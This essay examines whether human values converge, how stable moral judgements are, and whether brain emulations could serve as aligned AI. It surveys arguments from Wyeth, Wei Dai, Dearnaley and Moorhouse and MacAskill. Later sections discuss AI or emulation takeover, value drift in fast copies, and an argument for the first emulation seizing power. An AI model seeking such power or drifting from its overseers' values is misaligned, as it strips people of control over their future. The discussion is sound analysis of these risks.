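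Sharon Street's 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, defended the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics because their values are bizarre but contain no contradictions and don't depend on factual mistakes. Another example is a coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants to torture people for fun. For Street, what someone has reason to do depends on the values they start from, so a coherent eccentric makes no mistake. According to a commenter on the blog exapologist (2013), she softens this view by separating what is morally right from what someone has most reason to do. We could then still call Caligula's tortures wrong while admitting that he might not be persuaded by any argument.

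Eccentrics often look less coherent once someone fills in the details. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays might have preferences that change at midnight, so that every Tuesday he regrets what he arranged the day before. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell repeats Street's observation that such a man would be in conflict with himself, with his earlier selves arranging for his Tuesday self to suffer. Chappell thinks a different reading of the case is a fairer test.

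If even one coherent eccentric is possible, facts and consistency aren't enough to make all rational agents agree. A critic can reply that rationality also includes caring about the right things. But that would make anyone who persistently cares about the wrong things irrational by definition, so rational agents would converge even if no one changed their mind. The eccentrics are much weaker evidence about humans. The man who is indifferent to Tuesdays is hypothetical, and humans might start with values similar enough that reflection would lead them to agree, even though other rational creatures would not.

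### Which ideal self?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that reflection would lead even one person to a single set of values. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if they would value it after an ideal process of reflection. Someone has to decide which process is ideal, and he considers three ways to do so.

The simplest way to idealize someone's reflection is to give them full information. But a mind able to hold all of it would hardly resemble the original. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light whose appeal it can't explain to him, and it warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The order in which someone learns things could also affect what they end up valuing. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods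 but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether reading it would be education or brainwashing, knowing that afterwards he would call it education. And if facts can't settle how Ivo should weigh his father's survival against a natural death, there is no reason to think that having every fact would.

The second way is to let people reflect by whatever method they favour now. Their preferences about methods may conflict, or change with things as minor as the weather or breakfast. This option also assumes those preferences can't be mistaken, although Ivo might reasonably abandon a method once he saw where it led. The third is to use the method that the ideal self would endorse. This is circular because the method shapes the self that endorses it, so a process that brainwashed someone into loving paperclips could also make them grateful for it.

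Carlsmith still finds such imagined selves useful as advisers a person can overrule. He also expects them to agree about some things, since hardly any version of him would devote itself to eating bricks. But if Ivo has many possible ideal selves, some might agree with some versions of Marta while others never would, so it may make no sense to ask whether he and Marta would converge.

### Why present agreement may not last

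*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes the fullest case against expecting convergence. They think it unlikely that most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to act on it. They begin by explaining why present agreement is a poor guide to whether people would converge.

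People with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that a good life consists of satisfied preferences will both want to cure diseases. Once technology has provided these goods, the two will turn to what they want for its own sake. The first might design a life of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might think worse than an ordinary life. The essay compares their aims to two lists of improvements to make to the world. Both lists have curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty near the top, but they differ further down.

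People also agree because dissenting would harm them. In 1890, when the American government was putting heavy pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. These cases weaken Smith's evidence from history, because some of the agreement he credited to argument came from pressure.

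The world's values have moved towards liberal democracy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer explanations other than growing wisdom. Liberal countries happened to win the great conflicts of the twentieth century, liberal values may suit industrial economies, and international trade rewards conformity. If any of these is right, the trend could stop when conditions change. Much moral progress also happened because mistreated people protested, but chickens can't protest, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude.

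### Is reflection a random walk?

Another reason people still agree as much as they do may be that they have done little moral reflection so far. If two people set out from the same spot in directions that differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Further reflection could widen small moral differences in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views.

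People would converge only if reflection tended to bring their views together, because views that follow independent random walks drift apart. Suppose Marta and Ivo start with the same view, and each step of reflection moves each of them one unit in a random direction. After *n* steps, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*), or about 14 units after 100 steps, and it grows without limit.

Now suppose that before each step, each sibling moves a tenth of the way back to a shared centre, keeping 0.9 of the previous distance from it. The gap then levels off at √(2/(1 − 0.9²)), or about 3.2. The pull towards the centre also removes initial differences. If the siblings began 20 units apart, only about 0.1 units of that difference would remain after 50 steps.

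The table adds two other possibilities. In one, the siblings respond alike to most arguments, so their steps correlate at 0.9. In the other, each is pulled towards a different centre. The siblings start from the same position in every row.

| How they reflect | Gap after 100 steps | Gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, no pull | 14 | 141 |
| Similar steps, no pull | 4.5 | 45 |
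| Independent steps, pull to one shared centre | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Independent steps, pulls to centres 20 units apart | 20 | 20 |

A shared brain architecture could plausibly make people respond alike to the same argument. That alone would only slow the siblings' divergence, because they would need ten times as many steps to get equally far apart. To keep them close, the architecture would have to keep drawing everyone back toward the same views. Innate social drives might do this by repeatedly returning people to concern for others. But if the drives differ in strength from person to person, or if Ivo's church and Marta's hospital also pull on their views, the siblings could settle permanently on different ones.

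We can't tell from the model whether a common pull exists. People don't revise their values at random, and anyone who believes that good arguments lead towards the truth will reject the first row of the table. The stable division of opinion among philosophers could mean that opposing pulls hold them in place, or just that ten years of reflection amounts to very few steps.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would pull people strongly enough toward the same view if morality depends on people's attitudes. They point to "free parameters", questions that a moral view leaves open and that neither facts nor consistency can settle. For example, two people might both come to accept classical utilitarianism, on which only the total balance of pleasure over suffering matters. To converge, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds no human has had, and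 on which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare expecting this to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Methods of reflection have free parameters too, such as how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, and how far from their present values people are willing to go.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are skeptical of the common expectation that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They find it more plausible that hardly anyone would converge, and also more plausible that humans, aliens and AIs would all largely converge. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to lead people to exactly the same answer, so anything that did would have to be in the world or in the arguments, where other minds could find it too. If they are right, having a human brain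 contributes little to agreement after unlimited reflection.

That conclusion depends on how much agreement is necessary. Their essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people have to agree almost exactly. Less exact agreement is easier to reach. For example, two utilitarians might never agree on which kind of bliss is best, but still agree at once that a dying man may choose to be uploaded.

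### Would moral truth be enough?

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, people might converge by discovering those facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence would be more likely if realism were true, but they think the moral truth would probably strike most people as very strange, so people might discover it and not want to act on it.

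This problem arises on both main theories of how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that the moral truth is demanding have a reason not to learn it, much as someone might avoid a lecture on giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can hold a moral belief without caring about it, as many people seem to when they agree that they should give more but don't. So even if Parfit is right that people's beliefs would converge, their actions might not follow those beliefs.

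Superintelligent advisers would not necessarily make people converge. They could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might choose an AI that shares their outlook, as politicians today choose their advisers. People also might not act on the conclusions they expect reflection to reach. The essay gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner, who may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests first. Few people would give the money to strangers for that reason. An adviser also could not always explain the reasoning in a way that moved people, a task the essay compares to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

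Great wealth gives some reason for optimism, because people soon have enough of most things they want for themselves. Even a weak wish to do good could eventually direct most of a very rich person's spending. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but they note that selfish wishes can be endless too, such as a wish for another thousand years of bliss or for a collection of galaxies. Billionaires today give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of the $800 billion or so that their $16 trillion in wealth would yield at a 5 per cent return.

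The weakest step in this part of their argument is the claim that the moral truth would seem alien. If it were close to common sense, people would have little reason to avoid or ignore it. The authors also don't think everything depends on convergence. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because people with different values may be able to trade.

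### When small differences grow

How much any remaining disagreement matters depends on how strongly people optimise the future for their values. Yudkowsky argues that small differences in values could ruin a strongly optimised future, an idea known as value fragility. For example, if the designers of a future left out only our dislike of boredom, its inhabitants might replay one perfect experience for ever. Everyone might end up in an experience machine if the designers left out our wish for contact with reality.

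Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, connects this with the blogger Scott Alexander's point that the "tails come apart". Moral systems developed to fit familiar cases, so they mostly agree on those, such as that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they diverge in extreme cases. Alexander compares them to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. Taken to its extreme, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would mean people spending all their time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

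Disagreement about which future is best need not be a disaster. Suppose that Marta and Ivo each score a million possible futures, that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and that the two sets correlate at 0.9. They will usually have different favourites. Ivo's favourite will typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above average on his list and about 4.4 on Marta's, where her own favourite scores about 4.9. If Ivo's favourite is chosen, Marta loses only about a tenth of what she could have gained over an average future.

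Value is fragile only if the correlation between two sets of values breaks down among extreme options. Carlsmith describes the argument that it would, because the two sets may match in the narrow range of cases that people have met but be unrelated in the vast space that a powerful optimiser could search. He adds that the argument's defenders need to say much more about when and why this would happen. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that, although a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, computer programs trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave off the nose.

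If the argument for fragility works, it seems to apply between humans too. In discussions of AI, a "paperclipper" is an agent that would turn the universe into paperclips, or into anything else that is worthless to everyone but itself. Carlsmith asks whether most humans are paperclippers to one another. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and read the same blogs, but classical utilitarians' ideal is a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would be satisfied with an empty one.

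Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift as it reflects, because reality corrects false beliefs but not values. Carlsmith sees no reason why this would be true of AIs and not of people. Humans share bodies, genes and brain architecture, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to prevent the same drift. Someone who applied the argument consistently would distrust everyone else, and even their own future self, whose values might change after reading a book or falling in love.

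Carlsmith questions several of the assumptions behind this bleak conclusion, and he thinks that a great many humans would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips. He is also wary of judging people by what they would do as sole ruler of the galaxies, since much of the danger comes from giving anyone that position. He suggests that if small differences between humans turn out to be harmless even under strong optimisation, that would be some evidence that people have overstated how fragile value is in the case of AI.

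### What a difference costs

The damage also depends on whether each additional unit of a good thing is as valuable as the last. Suppose the siblings' views have moved closer, and both now see some value in communities of biological people and in communities of uploads. Ivo gives the biological communities a weight of 0.6 and the upload communities 0.4, and Marta does the opposite. Ivo has one unit of resources to divide, with *b* going to biological people and *u* to uploads.

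If value is linear, so that doubling the resources doubles the value, Ivo wants to maximise 0.6*b* + 0.4*u*, so he spends everything on biological communities. Marta values that result at 0.4. Spending everything on uploads would have given her 0.6, so she gets 67 per cent of the most she could have had.

If value is logarithmic, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so extra resources matter less and less. Ivo then maximises 0.6 ln *b* + 0.4 ln *u* by giving 60 per cent of the resources to biological communities and 40 per cent to uploads. Marta values this division at 0.4 ln 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.4, or about −0.754, and her own best division at about −0.673. She would lose the same 0.081 if she chose the division herself but had only 92 per cent of the resources, since *e*^−0.081 is about 0.92.

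The table uses that measure throughout, showing the share of the resources with which Marta could do equally well if she were in charge.

| Ivo's weights (biological, upload) | Marta's weights | Linear value | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 67% | 92% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 11% | 17% |
| 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 | 67% | 0% |

If value is logarithmic, Marta loses very little from a modest difference in weights. But if Ivo gives uploads no weight at all, as he seemed to when he first heard the clinic's offer, he devotes no resources to them and she loses everything. Yudkowsky's examples of fragility are of this second kind, since they leave out boredom or contact with reality completely. People who care about all the same things to different degrees may therefore be fairly safe letting one another decide. Even without producing convergence, a shared brain architecture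 could help a great deal if it ensures that nearly everyone gives some weight to each thing that other people value.

Differences in values matter more when value is linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. An example with only two goods understates the problem. If Ivo can choose among millions of possible experiences, he will spend everything on his favorite, which Marta may consider almost worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about wealth implies that this case could become more common. As people get richer, they satisfy the desires that weaken with abundance and spend the rest on desires that don't. A difference in values that mattered little when resources were scarce could therefore determine how most resources are used.

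## What does this mean for emulating one person?

A perfect copy of Marta would have her individual parameters as well as the architecture she shares with everyone else. It should therefore answer the clinic as she would, but it would not be answering for humanity, because Ivo and many others disagree with her. Even the narrower claim that the copy will do what Marta would have done assumes that she would have responded in only one way.

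### Does one person give one answer?

The simplest check is to ask people the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. About a week later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed. On average, 14 per cent of participants switched sides of the midpoint, with a range of 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas. Those who switched moved 3.6 points on average, so many of the changes were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

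These reversals were spread across many people. If everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40 per cent of people would never reverse, 40 per cent would reverse once, and 16 per cent twice. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 16 per cent.

Few participants seem to have reversed their answers because they had found a better argument. Of the 241 who returned for a third round, 16 per cent said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. People who had reversed once were also more likely to reverse again, which we wouldn't expect if an argument had persuaded them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that people are poor at reporting why they changed their minds, and that some of the instability may be careless answering. Answers were somewhat steadier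 between the second and third rounds.

The ratings from the first two rounds correlated at 0.66 on average, so roughly two-thirds of the differences between people were still there a week later. This supports premise 3, because most of the disagreement is more than a passing mood. Identical twins' answers to a typical political question in the Virginia survey correlated at 0.47. The questions were different, but a person's own earlier answer seems to predict their current one better than a twin's answer does, though still imperfectly. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral concerns were about as stable as the dilemma ratings, so the dilemmas are not unusual in this respect.

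Keswani, Cousins and colleagues got similar results with a more practical question in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Over three to five sessions, they showed 404 people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. People changed their answers to these pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they were most consistent when nearly every consideration favoured the same patient.

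The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed. If people had just been equally careless in every session, the gap between sessions would have made no difference, so some people's way of deciding had probably shifted, even though the sessions spanned only two weeks. Some participants considered fewer factors over time, either because they had become clearer about what mattered or because they were bored. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, and think the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary. Somebody would have to make the same decision about Marta before claiming that a copy was faithful to her values.

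People can also lose track of a moral opinion within minutes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements on a clipboard. Some rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of email. A hidden strip of paper then peeled away, which reversed the meaning of some statements but left the ratings unchanged. The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now the opposite of what they had said.

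Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three independent readers of the transcripts all agreed that 53 per cent had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. They may have trusted the form over their memory, since anyone can tick the wrong box. That would explain why they accepted the reversed answers, but not why so many defended them.

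These results are consistent with Marta having values. They suggest that she has settled answers where her reasons all support the same conclusion, and something closer to a range of possible answers where they conflict. Unfamiliar cases tend to bring values into conflict, so what Marta would do is least definite in the cases where people would most want an emulation's guidance.

### How copies of one person would part ways

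If Marta gives her usual answer with probability *p* each time someone asks, she will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A reversal rate of 14 per cent implies that *p* is about 0.92. If eleven copies of her voted, the majority would depart from her usual answer less than once in 10,000 votes. So copying a person could remove much of the noise from her judgements, an advantage over consulting the original.

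The vote helps much less when she is torn. If *p* is 0.55, the majority of eleven copies will depart from her usual answer 37 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the copies err independently. If they all read the clinic's brochure before Ivo's objections, the order may push them all the same way, as it does with philosophers who read trolley cases. The wording of the question may matter too. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in which how the researchers elicited a judgement could change which of two acts came out as more moral. Most such research gives different versions to different people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that this doesn't allow an accurate estimate of the size of these effects. Someone running many copies could vary the order and wording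 between them and see whether the answers changed.

Two copies that start in the same state, with identical inputs and no random noise, will always agree. They begin to differ as soon as their experiences do. Suppose one copy of Marta spends years advising hospitals while another negotiates with Ivo's church. At the start they are far more alike than identical twins, because they share every memory and connection strength. Over those years they have different colleagues, arguments and friendships, which can lead them to disagree, much as separate experience does with twins.

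Running a copy faster would speed this up. At 10,000 times human speed, a copy would live through about 27 years in a day, and an hour's conversation with Ivo would take it more than a year. It would have to spend nearly all its time alone or with other fast minds, and would miss the everyday objections that people use to correct one another. If reflection is even partly a random walk, the copy would also take thousands of steps for each step taken by the people relying on it.

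Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, expects drift of this kind unless someone acts to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying the original person to keep understanding her goals, let alone share them. An emulation of Marta's father couldn't do this, because the scan would destroy his brain and leave nobody to compare the copy with.

In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader said his own values had changed in ten years and a faster copy would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, since the person endorsing the change already has the new values. Marta could partly avoid the problem by writing down before the scan which changes she would accept. But she can't foresee every argument her copy will meet, and the Swedish experiment suggests that the copy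 might defend a forged list as readily as the real one. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that in earlier experiments people came to like an option more after researchers secretly replaced their choice with it. Whoever controls an emulation's records might therefore be able to change its values.

### Wyeth's plan and Wei Dai's objections

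Wyeth wants emulations despite these problems because he thinks they prove that a stronger mind can serve a weaker one. Someone could in principle scan a brain and run the copy faster. Wyeth believes his own copy would not plot against him, he would not exploit it, and both would still want to protect his family and save the world. He has never seen another convincing plan for making a very capable AI want what a person wants, and he suspects there may not be one.

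He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, but he expects nearly perfect agreement only for some people. He also rejects the idea of "human values", which he calls Platonism, and hopes only to match each AI to one person. He never claimed that his copy would speak for anyone else, so the argument from human disagreement doesn't refute him. But because people disagree, the success of his plan depends on how their copies get along.

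Wyeth proposes training a neural network from scratch to predict what one person will do, rather than waiting for brain scanning. The training would use recordings from that person's brain, which would become increasingly out of date. The network could match the person in familiar cases but differ in new ones, which Wyeth considers the main difficulty. The perfect copy discussed here is therefore a best case for his plan.

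Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, asked Wyeth why every other method should be so hard. Perhaps there are facts about how someone ought to turn emotions, drives and contradictory intuitions into definite preferences. Researchers could then discover them and build an AI that applied them, without emulating anyone. An emulation might even do worse, because the copied person might lack the ability or inclination to discover those facts. But if there are no such facts, and people can only keep thinking until they make up their minds, emulating a person may be the only way to find out what they want.

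Wyeth took the second view. He thought a person's values may be about as complex as the whole mind, in which case nobody could work them out exactly without running it. He also doubted that one person's values always end up the same, and guessed that the result depends on the person's environment. If he is right, even running Marta's mind would only show what she comes to want in the surroundings somebody chose for her, not what she really wants.

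Dai objected that a safety plan shouldn't rest on a metaethical assumption (one about what moral claims are and what could make them true), because philosophers disagree widely about these and are unlikely to agree in time. Wyeth replied that his plan didn't rest on one. He argued that if some emulations worked out their values, they could prosper, and if the most they could do was build an AI to work those values out, they would have plenty of time. If nobody could ever manage it, the problem would be more or less hopeless under any plan. This is a fair defence of using emulations to survive and gain time. It gives much less support to his stronger claim that only an emulation could serve a person perfectly, which still depends on the assumption Dai questioned.

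Dai also feared that people with the resources of entire stars or galaxies might do something terrible, or something harmless that wasted nearly all of the future's possible value. Wyeth shared the first fear. He thought good government among emulations could prevent the worst, though he admitted that humanity has factory farms despite its laws against animal cruelty. Waste worried him less. He could accept losing 10 or 20 per cent of the possible value if that prevented extinction, and he expected to lose less, because most of his preferences weaken as he satisfies them. This view is reasonable when people value the same things to different degrees, but if the emulated person gives no weight to something that Ivo treasures, Ivo could lose all of it.

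### Are uploads aligned with anyone?

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues against the assumption that a copy of a human must be safe because it has human values. Having human desires is different from wanting other people's desires fulfilled. He says the second is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love. If people reliably wanted what was good for one another, they would never have invented locks or police. Joseph Stalin had a human brain, and Dearnaley observes that very few autocrats have served their citizens' well-being.

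Dearnaley argues that uploads would not be aligned with each other either. They could run faster, copy themselves and improve their own minds, so each would have reason to fear falling behind. Someone who raised their IQ to 1,000 would still be at the mercy of someone like Stalin with an IQ of 10,000. Dearnaley therefore thinks that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and he reverses the usual proposal. He thinks people first need a well-aligned AI, at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, to enforce the law among uploads.

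He defines a well-aligned agent as one that has no desires for itself and wants only what is best for the people it serves, a standard he says not even good parents meet. An emulation could fall far short of this and still be safe enough to run a health service. His main examples also concern selfish or cruel people, whom careful selection might exclude, but Marta and Ivo would still disagree even if both were saints. For anyone who turned to emulation because they could not align an AI, his remedy assumes they have already solved that problem.

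His more practical proposal is to give each person who was once biological one vote, which all of that person's copies would have to share. Without this rule, Marta could win any election by making enough copies of herself. But the rule treats the copies as one person, and after a few decades of separate experience they might disagree about how to cast their vote.

### Whom to copy, and how many

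Wyeth suggests choosing the first emulations for their philosophical competence, so that no early misconception becomes permanent. Dai agrees that this would relieve one of his worries but expects many people to oppose it, because the people chosen would not be representative. For example, he thinks philosophical competence correlates with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented.

It's also doubtful how much selecting for competence would help. Professional philosophers are evenly divided over immortality, and the order of examples sways them as much as it sways other people. A panel of excellent philosophers might avoid simple confusions and still include both a Marta and an Ivo, or it might exclude one of them because the selectors took that person's view as a sign of incompetence. Early choices could also compound. Wyeth said that if he were among the first emulations, he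 would probably want the second batch to include many rationalists, the intellectual community in which he published his essay.

One reader of the essay worried about copying people who are charming but amoral, or people who are decent except that their highest value is controlling how others behave. In reply, Wyeth suggested copying more than ten people once the technology has been well tested, and perhaps everyone eventually, so that the others could band together against anyone dangerous, as people do now. The table shows how likely a randomly chosen group is to include at least one person who holds a particular view.

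| Share of people who hold the view | 1 emulation | 10 emulations | 100 emulations | 1,000 emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Emulating ten people would probably capture both sides of an evenly divided dispute but miss most rare opinions. Rare opinions matter if a small minority turns out to be right, as the first opponents of slavery did.

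In practice the group would not be random, because people would have to volunteer. Those who think that the scan kills, as Ivo may, would stay away. In Laakasuo's studies, people who approved of uploading tended to be more familiar with science fiction, more afraid of death and more Machiavellian. These links may be weaker among real volunteers, since approving of uploading is different from signing up for it. But even with many volunteers, a society of emulations would begin with a biased sample of human opinion about uploading, and manipulative people might be overrepresented.

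Copying many people also takes many times the resources, and the copies would still need a way to make decisions together. In the same discussion, Wyeth pointed out that a simulation of all humanity wouldn't have values of its own. Somebody would have to choose how the simulated people vote and interact, and he expected the outcome to depend on those choices.

### Giving no emulation sole power

If an emulated Marta needed an emulated Ivo's consent, neither could impose an answer on the other. But in the case of the clinic's offer, the law would then stay as it was, so whoever preferred the existing law would win by default. Requiring consent is more useful against irreversible acts, where waiting usually does less harm than a mistake.

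Majority voting avoids deadlock but disadvantages minorities. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in their Forethought essay that a majority could ban something that matters little to it but greatly to the minority. If most emulations slightly disliked religious communities that refuse uploading, they could abolish those communities and lose almost nothing themselves.

Shared power may also be hard to keep. If two emulations start with equal resources, and one grows its share by 10 per cent a month and the other by 12, the second will have three times as much as the first after five years and nearly nine times as much after ten. Advantages this small are enough to produce the race Dearnaley describes. A commenter on Wyeth's essay also feared outside competition, expecting that a company using only faithful human copies could lose to a rival that built minds with far larger working memories and no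 concern for staying human. Wyeth replied that governments could outlaw reckless modifications, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves without losing their values. A ban would work only if governments had kept control, and nobody has done the research needed for emulations to improve themselves in this way.

### Bargaining, and the danger of threats

People who will never agree may still be able to trade. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Similarly, people with ordinary tastes could turn the Milky Way into a conventional utopia and leave all the other galaxies to utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible, which would give each side nearly everything it wanted.

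Gains from trade depend on the parties wanting different things. Suppose Ivo assigns 90 points to the resources near Earth and 10 to everything further away, while Marta, who thinks uploads can live anywhere, does the opposite. If they split both kinds of resource evenly, each gets 50 points. If Ivo takes the nearby resources and Marta takes the rest, each gets 90. But if both assign 90 points to the nearby resources, no trade can bring their combined total above 100. People with similar outlooks can therefore have less to gain from trade than people with very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two believers who both prize worship but disagree about which god to worship, and who could each bargain more profitably with an environmentalist than with each other.

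Some goods satisfy two values at once. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could create beings that have both. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such combinations will help much if people with the dominant views want as many resources as possible, because each view's ideal will probably be too specific to combine with another's. They also think trade works only if power is spread widely enough for people with better views to have something to bargain with, the parties can trust contracts, and no majority can forbid what a minority wants to buy. They expect advanced AI to help with contracts and with finding good bargains, but it would do nothing to spread power.

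People with different values can trade, but they can also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, he would have preferred a world without her. Decent people are less likely to make such threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do.

Even a few threats could ruin the result if they are carried out. Suppose a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 19 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Spending 5 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats would then cancel the benefit of the other 95 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on them because the ideas might encourage someone. They still conclude that it is worth sacrificing a lot to prevent threats.

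Emulation would probably make threats easier. One commenter on Wyeth's essay feared that people would keep private servers full of emulations and do anything they liked to them undetected. Whoever had a copy of Marta's father could threaten to hurt him, or make a thousand copies and threaten to hurt them all. Preventing this would require close inspection of private computers, which would give the inspectors a great deal of power.

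### Would a single ruler reflect well?

Some people think none of these arrangements is necessary. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. On this view, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. Anyone who believes this has little reason to care whether Marta or Ivo is the first emulation.

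The readers' view requires that reflection leads almost everyone to the same values and that people then act on them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt both. An emulated ruler's answers to hard questions might also depend on the order in which it met the arguments, and if it ran fast enough, nobody else could follow its reasoning in time to object. Dai was willing to consider uploading carefully selected people but still found the idea frightening because power might corrupt them. How people behave in ordinary life can't rule that out, since hardly anyone has had such power.

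Pessimism about convergence also seems to give Marta a reason to become the first emulation and take control, since other people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to her. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this argument for seeking power. They imagine someone with a billionth of all power who increases it a hundredfold. The future would then be worth about a millionth of what it would be worth to that person if they had all the power. If people's values broadly converge, the same person could do more good by slightly raising humanity's chances of survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore recommend acting as though convergence were likely, but they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their own power enormously. The first person to become a fast, copyable mind might be able to do that, so their reply to the argument is weakest for emulation.

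### A stranger or an arbitrary mind

The alternative to an emulation may be an AI whose values nobody knows, rather than a wise and impartial ruler. Dearnaley stresses that human uploads are not aligned, but concedes that most humans have a conscience and some sense of fairness, and are not as badly misaligned as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A stranger who disagreed with Marta about uploading would probably still want her to live and have some say in what happened to her.

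When resources are abundant, even a little concern could be enough to keep people alive. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an emulation that cared only slightly about humanity could leave the biosphere the sunlight it needs and still use the rest. Wyeth's modest claim, that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, could therefore matter a great deal if the concern extended to other people. An AI that gave humans no weight would have no reason to leave them anything. Emulation looks much better as protection against extinction than as a way to get the future Ivo would have chosen.

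But human values also include hatred, revenge and the belief that some people deserve torment. A paperclip maximiser might kill everyone for their atoms, but it would have no interest in making them suffer. One of Wyeth's commenters was sure that at least one person would lovingly recreate Hell and send people there if they had the power. Human rulers might be better than an arbitrary AI on average and still cause some of the worst possible outcomes. This strengthens the case for selecting people carefully and never letting one person rule alone.

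The AI in the comparison need not be arbitrary either. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that an AI might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He thought the AI models of the time were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, though he accepted that training them for more independent work could change this. An AI or a human who seized power would hardly be typical, however. If people chose Marta for emulation because she was unusually decent, Davidson's comparison with a random person would understate how well she might do. How she compared with an AI would depend on how much its developers knew about its motives, and on whether anyone could still overrule her.
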